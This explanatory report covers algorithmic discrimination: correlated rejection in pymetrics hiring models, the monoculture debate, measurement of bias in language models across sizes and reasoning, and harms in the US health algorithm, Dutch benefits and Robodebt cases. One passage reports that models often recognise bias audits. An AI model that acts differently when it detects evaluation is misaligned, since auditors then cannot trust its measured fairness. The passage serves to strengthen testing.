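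The same people were rejected repeatedly partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. One poor set of results could count against someone throughout that period. Pymetrics also used 42 models at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score twice. But few applicants did so, and most of the overlap came from different models that scored the same game results similarly.

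The researchers then checked whether repeated rejection also exceeds the baseline when employers don't share a vendor. They reanalysed the data from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, treating applications that shared a name and certain other details as coming from one person. The results were close to the baseline. They conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to having one provider assess everybody.

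This comparison doesn't prove that shared software caused the excess over the baseline. Kline, Rose and Walters designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ, and employers who never communicate will still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection each time, while the other half are weak and have a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%. If the decisions were separate, about 0.3% of applicants would still be rejected ten times out of ten, almost 30 times the 0.01% that the simple formula gives. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and that this limits their finding on repeated rejection, though not their finding on adverse impact.

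Many people can fail everywhere even when the excess is low. In the experiment with invented applicants, 29% of those who applied for four positions heard back from none of them, nearly three times the pymetrics rate. The employers called back about a quarter of applicants, while pymetrics recommended more than half. A strict selection process can shut out more people than a lenient one, even if its decisions are independent and the lenient one's are correlated.

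### Applying more widely

Because the researchers could ask pymetrics to rerun its models, they could also find out what would have happened if people had applied for more jobs. They sampled 1,000 applicants and got results for 939 of them from 495 models. All 939 were recommended by at least some of the models, and the least successful person was recommended by 52, or about 11%.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version. They reasoned that people assessed by the same model might want similar jobs, so each person's set included every model that had assessed anyone they shared a model with. This raised the average number of available models from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then simulated applications by drawing models at random from each person's set. It took 25 applications to bring the rate of rejection by every model drawn below 0.1%, compared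 with ten if decisions had been independent.

At least one model recommended each person in the sample, but some people would have had to search much harder to find one that did. The person with 52 recommendations would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all of ten randomly chosen models, and about a 6% chance with 25. Each recommendation would only have led to a human recruiter, who might still have said no. People who can't afford a long search, or who give up after a dozen rejections, might never reach the employer whose model would have recommended them.

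### The same number of jobs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the claim that monoculture leaves more people without work, mainly on the grounds that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though the choice affects which ten.

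The argument also shows that a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by every other firm that uses the same ranking. If there are at least two jobs, the first firm hires the top-ranked candidate, who is then unavailable, and the next firm hires the runner-up.

Hedden and Raghavan consider a case in which Firm 1 and then Firm 2 each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every possible ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

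If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and Cat misses out only in the two where she is last.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. Firm 1 ranks Ann first in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 ranks Ben above Cat in three of its six, so Cat misses out this way in six pairs. She also misses out in the six pairs where Firm 1 ranks Ben first and Firm 2 ranks Ann above her. That makes 12 of 36 pairs, so Cat's risk is one in three under either system, as is everyone else's.

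Separate algorithms can even be worse than a shared one for a good all-round candidate. If Firm 1 ranks three candidates Ann, Cat, Ben, and Firm 2 ranks them Ben, Cat, Ann, each firm hires its first choice and Cat gets neither job.

The simple formula for repeated rejection assumes instead that each employer accepts everyone who passes a fixed mark. Under that assumption, more algorithms mean more successful applicants, but only because it lets the number of jobs grow. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues had conceded part of this point in 2022, when they wrote that some people must be rejected everywhere if candidates outnumber openings.

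The argument also affects how to add up the harm. In the earlier invented case, banks refused two million good borrowers from a minority, who lost $6 billion. Hedden and Raghavan treat lending as similar to hiring, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. If the banks lent that money to other people, those people gained something, so the net loss to the economy was smaller than $6 billion, but the minority was no better off. The argument therefore weakens a case for catastrophe based on total economic loss more than it weakens one based on harm to a protected group.

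This argument about hiring does not carry over to every use of AI. If all hospitals used a model that misread images of darker skin, a missed diagnosis for one patient would not lead to a correct one for another. Hedden and Raghavan make no claim about medicine or criminal justice, where decisions are structured differently. They also admit that their models leave out features of real job markets, where firms advertise at different times and nobody applies to every firm.

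### The same people every year

Even if the number of jobless people doesn't change, it matters whether they are the same people each year. A year without work is bad, but ten years can ruin a person's finances and health, and recruiters may take the gap in employment as a bad sign. If employers shared an algorithm whose ratings of applicants never changed, the same people would stay out of work.

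Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings would change. They add that separate algorithms can be just as rigid. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three people Ann, Ben, Cat and Firm 2 ranks them Cat, Ben, Ann. Each firm hires its first choice, so Ben is left without a job. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, but they still hire Ann and Cat between them, and Ben misses out again. If the firms shared an algorithm, any change in who came last would change who missed out.

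This shows that long-term exclusion is possible under both systems, but not that it is equally likely. The pymetrics data point to one way monoculture can prolong bad luck. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try a different recruiter the next day, but pymetrics kept the same game results on file for 330 days. This is a design flaw that a shared system could avoid by letting people retake the test sooner.

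Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that monoculture can stop employers from discovering their mistakes. If an algorithm underrates a certain kind of candidate and nobody hires such people, employers never get the evidence that would correct it. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms that chose from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from the results. Firms that began with separate information about the candidates made better choices overall than firms that began with the same information.

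Minorities may suffer most from this failure to learn. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues, who used interview and hiring data from a large US company. An algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose predicted scores were uncertain selected a more diverse group than algorithms that chose the candidates with the highest predicted scores.

A single algorithm could in principle avoid the problem. When Hedden and Raghavan pooled all the firms' initial information into one shared assessment, the firms made better choices than under either of the other systems. But they doubt this would be practical, because someone would have to collect judgements from hiring managers at every firm, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

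### When a whole group loses out

For large-scale discrimination, the most important question is whether monoculture makes it more likely that an entire protected group will be shut out. At first glance, it seems to. If ten of 100 candidates for 90 jobs belong to a minority, one biased algorithm is enough to rank all ten at the bottom, whereas 90 separate algorithms would be very unlikely to all do so.

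Hedden and Raghavan point out that this overlooks the many other ways the ten could end up without jobs. With separate algorithms, each of them could rank near the top every time and still lose each job to a different rival. If we know nothing about the algorithms, any ten people are equally likely to be the ones without jobs, and the minority's risk is the same under both systems.

The result depends on what one knows about the available algorithms. If each of them ranks all members of some group at the bottom, having every employer use the same one guarantees that a whole group is shut out. If employers use a mixture of algorithms, each group might still find an employer whose algorithm is biased against a different group. If no available algorithm has such an extreme bias, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture might do so by accident. Hedden and Raghavan don't think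 any of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others.

The bias at pymetrics was much milder than in these extreme cases, since its models recommended more than half of the applications from Black people. When bias is mild, the benefit of using separate algorithms depends largely on whether employers are biased against the same group. If one employer's model underrates women and another's underrates older people, an applicant underrated by one may be judged more fairly by the other. Separate algorithms help little if all of the models underrate the same minority, perhaps because they learned from similar records.

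Human prejudice varies between employers. As Bommasani, Creel and colleagues note, 21% of the firms in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Black applicants could do better by avoiding the worst fifth of employers, if they could identify them. If every firm used the same algorithm, all employers could become equally biased, and avoiding some of them would no longer help. A shared algorithm could also help applicants by replacing the worst employers' judgement with fairer decisions. The effect depends on how biased the algorithm is compared with the human judgement it replaces.

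In the pymetrics data, one vendor built all the models, but about 89% of the positions with enough data did not have adverse impact on Black applicants. A Black applicant assessed by a biased model therefore had a reasonable chance of being assessed by a fairer one at the next employer. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues don't break down systemic rejection by race, so it is unclear whether Black applicants were more likely than others to be rejected everywhere they applied.

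### Finding and fixing the bias

Hedden and Raghavan see one advantage in monoculture, because it may make discrimination easier to detect and correct. If a single ranking determines who gets a job, an auditor can test that ranking. With dozens of algorithms, the outcome also depends on how they interact and which firm hires first, so it may be impossible to tell what caused a group's disadvantage.

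The 2026 study supports this to some extent. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues could study 156 employers because one company held all the records. They could also run the models on people who had never applied, which nobody can do with human recruiters.

But a shared algorithm is easier to audit only if someone independent has access to it and uses the right test. pymetrics held the evidence of bias and had published audits of its pooled data, but those audits had shown no measurable bias, Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told the trade publication HR Dive. The disparities became visible only after outside researchers obtained the records and separated them by position. The researchers depended on the vendor's cooperation, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

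### Recommendations and jobs

The hiring study doesn't refute Hedden and Raghavan, because the two papers measure different things. The pymetrics models recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, with no limit on the number of recommendations. If the models had been less correlated, more people could have received at least one recommendation without anyone else losing all of theirs. Jobs are limited, however, and the data don't record who got one. Correlated models may have denied thousands of people any human consideration without changing the number of people out of work.

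Hedden and Raghavan think that passing the first stage often has little value for someone who doesn't get the job, though they grant that an interview can bring practice and confidence. Creel gives more weight to passing the first stage. In later work that draws on contractualist ethics, which asks what rules people could reasonably reject, she holds that an applicant has had a chance only if a human considers the application. This disagreement is about what employers owe to the people they turn down, so the data can't settle it.

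The data show that software from one vendor can reject the same people more often than independent decisions would, and that an audit that pools results across jobs can miss bias in particular ones. They contain much less information about how long anyone stayed out of work. pymetrics served only a small part of the labour market, and someone rejected by all of its models might have found work the same week through an employer that didn't use it.

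To find out, researchers would have to follow applicants into later employment. Ideally, they would compare places where many employers adopted or dropped a shared system at a known time. Hedden and Raghavan call for such natural experiments. Results might also differ for newer products, because vendors now build screening tools on language models, which can carry biases of their own. The pymetrics data come from game-based assessments and end in 2022. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a post on the study for Stanford University, the researchers say that much of the technology's impact is still unclear.

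## Whether bias grows or shrinks as models become more capable

If language models become less biased as they become more capable, large-scale discrimination is mainly a problem of older and cheaper products, and replacing them will reduce it. If models become more biased, discrimination is more like the dangers that frontier developers already test for. The answer also matters legally, because the EU AI Act limits its "systemic risk" category to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

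Whether more capable models show more bias depends on the test. Newer models rarely give openly prejudiced answers, but larger models have often done worse than smaller ones on tests of hidden associations. In hiring audits, most recent models show little or no gap between groups, and the gaps that remain usually favour women and Black applicants.

### How researchers measure bias in a language model

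Researchers often measure bias with a set of questions that have fixed answers. One widely used set, BBQ, has about 58,000 questions built from 325 templates. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an old man and a younger man are talking in a park, and the model is asked which one has trouble remembering things. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. Another version adds that the old man was helping the younger one remember something, which tests whether the model follows the evidence.

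BBQ usually states the group, and developers have trained models to be careful when a group is stated, so the benchmark can miss a bias that appears only when a model has to infer the group. It also tests a model's answers to questions about people rather than its decisions on their applications.

Matched-résumé tests come closer to a real decision. Researchers put different names on copies of one résumé and compare the model's evaluations. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan tested human employers this way in 2004 and found that white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names. Because the copies are otherwise identical, the name must explain any consistent difference. But names also suggest social class, and they are a poor signal of age.

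A more basic limit is that the method detects only reactions to the name. The hypothetical software that rewarded an unbroken work record would pass, since both copies of a résumé would show the same career gaps, but it would still reject more women. Matched résumés test for something close to direct discrimination and can miss disparate impact entirely.

Association tests adapt a tool from psychology, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with particular words. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of words and had them attach one of two labels to each. In one run, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", of which five were humanities, and seven "boy", of which five were sciences. The score is the sum of those two proportions minus one, in this case 5/7 + 5/7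 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. Employers don't use models to sort words in this way, so the scores matter only if they predict the decisions models make. Psychologists still dispute whether the human test predicts people's decisions.

A newer approach tests decisions by AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models screen job applicants, assess loans and judge how urgently patients need care. In some conditions, the model first had to reason step by step or stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Such tests can reveal bias that question sets miss, but each "agent" here was a single model reply, and no outside tools ran. A working agent might search databases and pass its results to other software, and bias could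 enter at either step.

### Models that pass the explicit tests

By 2024 there was good evidence that models could avoid open prejudice and still treat people unequally. That year, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models responded differently to African American English and standard American English.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and published a later version of their study in PNAS in 2025. One model, GPT-4, looked almost unbiased on existing tests. When a BBQ question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly identified this 98% of the time. But on the association test, the models showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. In one run, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black".

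The researchers also designed decision tasks to match the stereotypes. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial post more often than not. Across all the stereotypes, a one-point increase in GPT-4's association score, the whole distance from no bias to a perfect stereotype, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Ordinary differences in score are smaller and predict much less.

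The forced comparison probably explains much of this result. When Bai and colleagues showed GPT-4 one profile at a time and asked for a yes or no, the bias shrank but did not disappear. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants against each other might therefore get more biased results than one who uses the same model with a pass mark.

A high association score may also have some benefit. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model with no stereotypical associations, because it might be unable to recognize stereotypes.

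### Size, training and reasoning

Among the eight models, the larger ones tended to have stronger biased associations, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes by testing Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes, in *Explicit vs. Implicit*. They measured implicit bias by having a model choose names to fill the gaps in a sentence contrasting two attributes, such as good and bad. To measure explicit bias, they put the groups into the sentence and asked the model how much it agreed. Explicit bias fell as models grew and were trained on more data, while implicit bias rose. Alignment training, which adjusts a model to behave as its developer wants, greatly reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias roughly unchanged. One plausible explanation is that larger models learn the patterns in human writing, including stereotypes,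 more thoroughly, and that alignment training mainly changes what they will openly endorse.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) found a similar divergence over four generations of OpenAI models. To measure explicit bias, they described a choice, such as leaving home before a flood, and asked the model which group the person who made it probably belonged to. To measure implicit bias, they had the model invent 100 people from each group and make the choice as each of them. They tested 12 combinations, each pairing a scenario with gender, race or political views.

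| Model | Cases of explicit bias, out of 12 | Cases of implicit bias, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 11 |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence of growing discrimination than it appears. GPT-3 scored well partly because it tended to make the same choice whichever person it was simulating. GPT-4o based its choices on each invented person's details and exaggerated their effect. When officials advised against joining a protest, 99 of its 100 Asian characters stayed away, and none of its Black characters did. This is crude stereotyping, and it would distort any policy research that relied on simulated people. But the model was imitating members of a group rather than judging them, so we can infer little from the result about how it would treat their job applications.

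Vedula and colleagues tested 11 more recent models by replacing BBQ's group labels with hints, such as a person having wrinkles or praying five times a day. Eight of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is completely stereotypical, these eight averaged 0.05 with the labels and 0.31 with the hints.

Model size had no consistent effect. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.39, worse than the 8-billion-parameter version's 0.31, but OpenAI's two open-weight models scored 0.34 and 0.33 although one is six times as large as the other. Three closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, tested on fewer questions, scored between 0.03 and 0.10. All three were their developers' lighter models, so training probably explains their better scores more than size does.

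Progress was also uneven between groups. Showing the open-weight models five worked examples cut their average implicit bias by 79%, to 0.06, but bias about caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia, remained at 0.23. This was the worst form of bias, and a developer who tested only for the forms that American researchers usually study would have missed it.

Models have also become more capable through reasoning, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' association test on 15 stereotypes, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average bias score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but that comparison used two different models, one of which had reasoning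 built in. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

Apsel and Jones then tested words that have no social meaning but tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as "cause", which often appears near "damage" or "illness". Reasoning did not weaken those associations, so it doesn't seem to erase what a model has learned about language. It may instead let the model detect and avoid stereotypes. That would also be consistent with the difference between developers' models, since alignment training varies by developer.

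Models can become more capable in several ways, and these can have opposite effects on bias. More data and more parameters strengthened biased associations in some model families, while reasoning weakened them in others. None of these experiments made a frontier model more capable while holding everything else constant, so they can't establish whether bias generally grows or shrinks with capability.

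### What hiring audits find

Résumé audits test decisions more directly, and their results have changed considerably in a short time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which software that matched résumés to jobs favoured white names in 85% of comparisons.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports one of the largest audits of language models. The researchers gave each of 14 models 24,024 matched pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real American job adverts, and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. This gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large US employers. The model gave both applicants the same answer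 in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it recommended only the applicant with the white name 953 times and only the applicant with the Black name 443 times.

The 13 newer models did not repeat this pattern. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with complete results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

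Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected for the bias in models' training data and then moved closer to neutrality. This fits the OpenAI models, but only one model in the audit dates from before 2024, and the researchers did not examine how any developer trained its models. The larger Llama model was more neutral on race than the smaller one. It favoured Black names by 0.16 points, which was not significant, while the smaller model favoured them by 3.01. On the association tests, however, bias in the Llama family had increased with model size.

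A preference for Black or female applicants is still discrimination against white or male ones. But which group is disadvantaged affects the case for treating discrimination as catastrophic. Hacker and colleagues' case depends partly on disadvantages compounding one another, and a small bias against a group that is doing well elsewhere is less likely to start that process than the same bias against a group that is already behind.

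These audits used very simple prompts, and realistic ones can produce much larger gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with tests in which leading models showed little bias when told not to discriminate. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the prompt still told the models not to discriminate, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and female candidates over male ones.

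Removing names did not solve the problem either, because membership of a historically Black college's alumni network also affected the models' decisions. The models' explanations for those decisions sounded neutral, so an employer who read them would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models themselves. They found the direction in which a model's average internal activity differed between texts about different groups, then moved the activity to the midpoint along that direction. Gaps between groups usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, with little loss of general ability in most models. This method requires access to a model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't have.

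Context can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name distinctive of any race than when it had no name. A Claude model rated well-qualified résumés higher when they had such names.

Random variation can also look like bias. Morla and colleagues compared six groups and, in an early draft, divided the gap between the highest and lowest group by the typical difference between two identical runs. They got about 2.4 and took this for a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so they would have got nearly the same result if names had no effect. After correcting this, they found only a small effect in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest. The effect was less than a third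 of one standard deviation across repeated runs.

The most recent audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found almost no evidence of bias. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, loan applicants and triage patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The ratings showed a possible preference for Black applicants of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

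To check whether their null result could be due to an insensitive test, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their data. Their method reliably found the large gaps but not the smallest ones. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found when models ranked requests for charity, but they could not rule it out for rankings in lending and triage. They also used minimal prompts without company details, so their result does not contradict Karvonen and Marks's. The newer models might still become biased in a realistic setting.

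### Why laboratory tests predict real decisions poorly

Current models can often recognize bias tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The rankings were much the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties may simply reflect identical text. To disguise the test, the researchers varied the candidates' qualifications and balanced them across racial groups. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the hiring results still showed no racial gap. This makes the finding more credible than one from an obvious test.

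In the disguised test, candidates listed first were ranked slightly higher, a difference at least comparable to any effect of race. Listing applicants in random order would spread that advantage among them, but if many employers list them alphabetically, the same people could benefit each time.

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) shows how a biased system can pass a reasonable-looking test. Zollo and colleagues used five small models to summarise 250 résumés for a social work job, with names typical of four racial or ethnic groups. On a standard measure of how closely a summary matches a reference text, each model scored about equally well for every group. But when another model chose whom to interview based on Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected white candidates at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic ones. The gap shrank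 considerably when the names were hidden from Llama-2-7B. A developer who checked only summary quality would have missed the bias, and might have picked Llama-2-7B because its summaries scored highest.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking of models. Zollo and colleagues used seven models to write hostile questions about women, then measured how often four chatbots gave toxic replies. Llama3-8B looked the worst overall, but the best on questions written by Mistral-7B, one of the seven. In another experiment, Google's Gemma-2-9B produced fewer toxic replies than the smaller Gemma-2-2B to single messages, but more after a few exchanges about mathematics or health. Anyone using these two models to study whether bias grows with size would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the length of the conversation.

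Users can also change a system after its developer has tested it. Raising one setting in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 made its pictures of Latina women far more sexualised, while its pictures of other women changed little.

These experiments used small models and a simulated manager, so they show that tests can mislead but don't measure how often real products discriminate. Averages can also mislead, as the pymetrics study found with real applicants. The main figures from Gao and colleagues are averages over thousands of job adverts, so a figure near zero could hide a preference for white applicants in some jobs and for Black applicants in others.

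### A model's tendency and its reach

In simple hiring tests, applicants' names have little effect on the newest models audited so far, and the models with a detectable bias mostly favour women and Black applicants. There is much less evidence on lending, triage, caste, dialect and realistic workplace prompts, and name-based audits can't detect disparate impact. None of the language-model audits described here followed real applicants through a real hiring process.

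The evidence above concerns how differently a model treats groups in an average decision, but the harm also depends on how many decisions the model influences. If Llama's small model screened 100,000 applications from white people, a gap of 3 percentage points would mean about 3,000 fewer callbacks for them. Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test could not rule out a gap of about half a point. If a model with a gap that size screened ten million applications from the disadvantaged group, they would lose 50,000 callbacks.

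A model does not have to be advanced to affect many people. The pymetrics models, which scored simple online games, assessed 3.4 million people. Hacker and colleagues argue more generally that many kinds of model can cause large-scale discrimination, not only the most advanced. A cheap model adopted by a popular vendor could do more damage than a frontier model that few employers use for hiring.

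Frontier models may still deserve special attention. A more capable model might be better at inferring someone's race from their college or a turn of phrase, and at recognising an audit. Employers may also trust it with decisions they would not have left to an older model. Total discrimination could then increase even if the bias in each decision fell.

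## How large the harm has been in documented cases

Audits of a model can measure its bias, but not the harm done when an institution acts on its output. Investigators have documented that harm in five well-known cases: a US health care algorithm, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme, a police data platform in Xinjiang, and Facebook's ranking algorithms in Myanmar.

Learned models clearly disadvantaged a protected group in the first two cases, but the known harm is far below the numerical thresholds for catastrophe. The worst harm occurred in Xinjiang and Myanmar, where states persecuted minorities and biased models account for much less of the harm.

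### The US health care algorithm

The clearest example of a model causing discrimination is a health care algorithm that measured patients' needs by the cost of their past care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed it in *Science* in 2019. A hospital used its scores to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

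The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those put forward automatically, but would have made up 46.5% if equally ill patients had been given equal priority. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses.

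This was disparate impact produced by a learned model, although people had chosen what the model should predict. No government policy required that choice.

The total harm is much less certain. The figure of 200 million people, often mentioned in reports of the case, is an industry estimate of how many Americans this whole class of tools scores each year. It includes white patients and people too healthy to need the programme, so it does not measure how many people were harmed. Obermeyer and colleagues did not estimate how many patients became sicker or died because they missed out. Such an estimate would require knowing how much the programme helped the patients it accepted.

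The model was fairly easy to improve. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new version, which predicted health as well as cost, reduced this excess by 84%, but it did not help the patients whom the old version had already passed over.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

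In the Netherlands, the damage to families is better documented, but the algorithm's share of it is harder to isolate. From 2013 the tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Because nationality was itself an input, this was closer to direct discrimination than the health care case.

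The model only selected people for checks, and the worst harm came from what officials did next. For years, the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros, over a small mistake or a missing document. It refused normal repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. Officials also investigated groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and they didn't need a risk score to do so. If the authority had removed nationality from the model and changed nothing else, it would have spared some foreign parents but treated some Dutch parents just as harshly instead.

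No reliable figure exists for how many victims the model selected, or how many of those it would not have selected without the nationality indicator. The scandal's totals are therefore an upper limit on the harm from algorithmic discrimination, and probably well above the true figure.

*Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2026), a list of official answers to the Dutch parliament's finance committee, reports that the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025. By then, the government had spent about €6.9 billion of the €11.6 billion set aside for redress. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. There is no established count of deaths.

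The government's spending is an imperfect measure of what families lost. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum, which may be more than some of them had lost. That basic compensation accounts for only about €1.7 billion of the spending, and the rest includes other support and the cost of running the operation. The spending also misses some of the harm, because money cannot give children back the years their families were in debt.

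Compensation has also been slow. The government rejected 14,805 parents at its first check and later recognised them as victims. Judges set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for further damages and 3,300 had completed that process. In September, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that a foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month. It needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

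The number of people entitled to compensation may still grow. The court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling in December, the week after it was published (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler system but reached about ten times as many people as the Dutch government has recognised as victims. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, describes how it worked. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported while receiving benefits.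 It told anyone who could not explain a discrepancy to repay the supposed overpayment.

For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in six months, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other six months, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging those earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person wrongly appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Averaging works for people with steady earnings all year, but many people who claim benefits for part of a year have uneven earnings.

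According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking their tax refunds or money from their bank accounts. Politicians and journalists often say that more than half a million people were affected.

The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme and was confident there had been others. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement allows claims by people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

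The Australian government refunded the money it had taken under the robodebt scheme, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. The second settlement adds A$475 million in compensation. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Many will be able to choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia expects payments for individual assessments to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*), almost nine years after the scheme ended.

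Robodebt did not use a learned model. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) points out that the algorithm was simple enough for its harms to be "entirely predictable from the outset". Government lawyers had raised concerns in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and the scheme continued despite many tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Almost all the responsibility therefore lies with ministers and officials, who could have done the same calculation with a spreadsheet, though automation let them apply it to far more people.

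Robodebt did not single out a protected group, but it could still have had a disparate impact if some groups were more likely to have irregular earnings or less able to find old payslips. National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* quotes Professor Altman's warning that algorithms could not take account of Indigenous people's living conditions. This makes a disparate impact plausible, but researchers would have to compare rates of false debts between groups to establish one.

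### Narayanan's objection to the lens of discrimination

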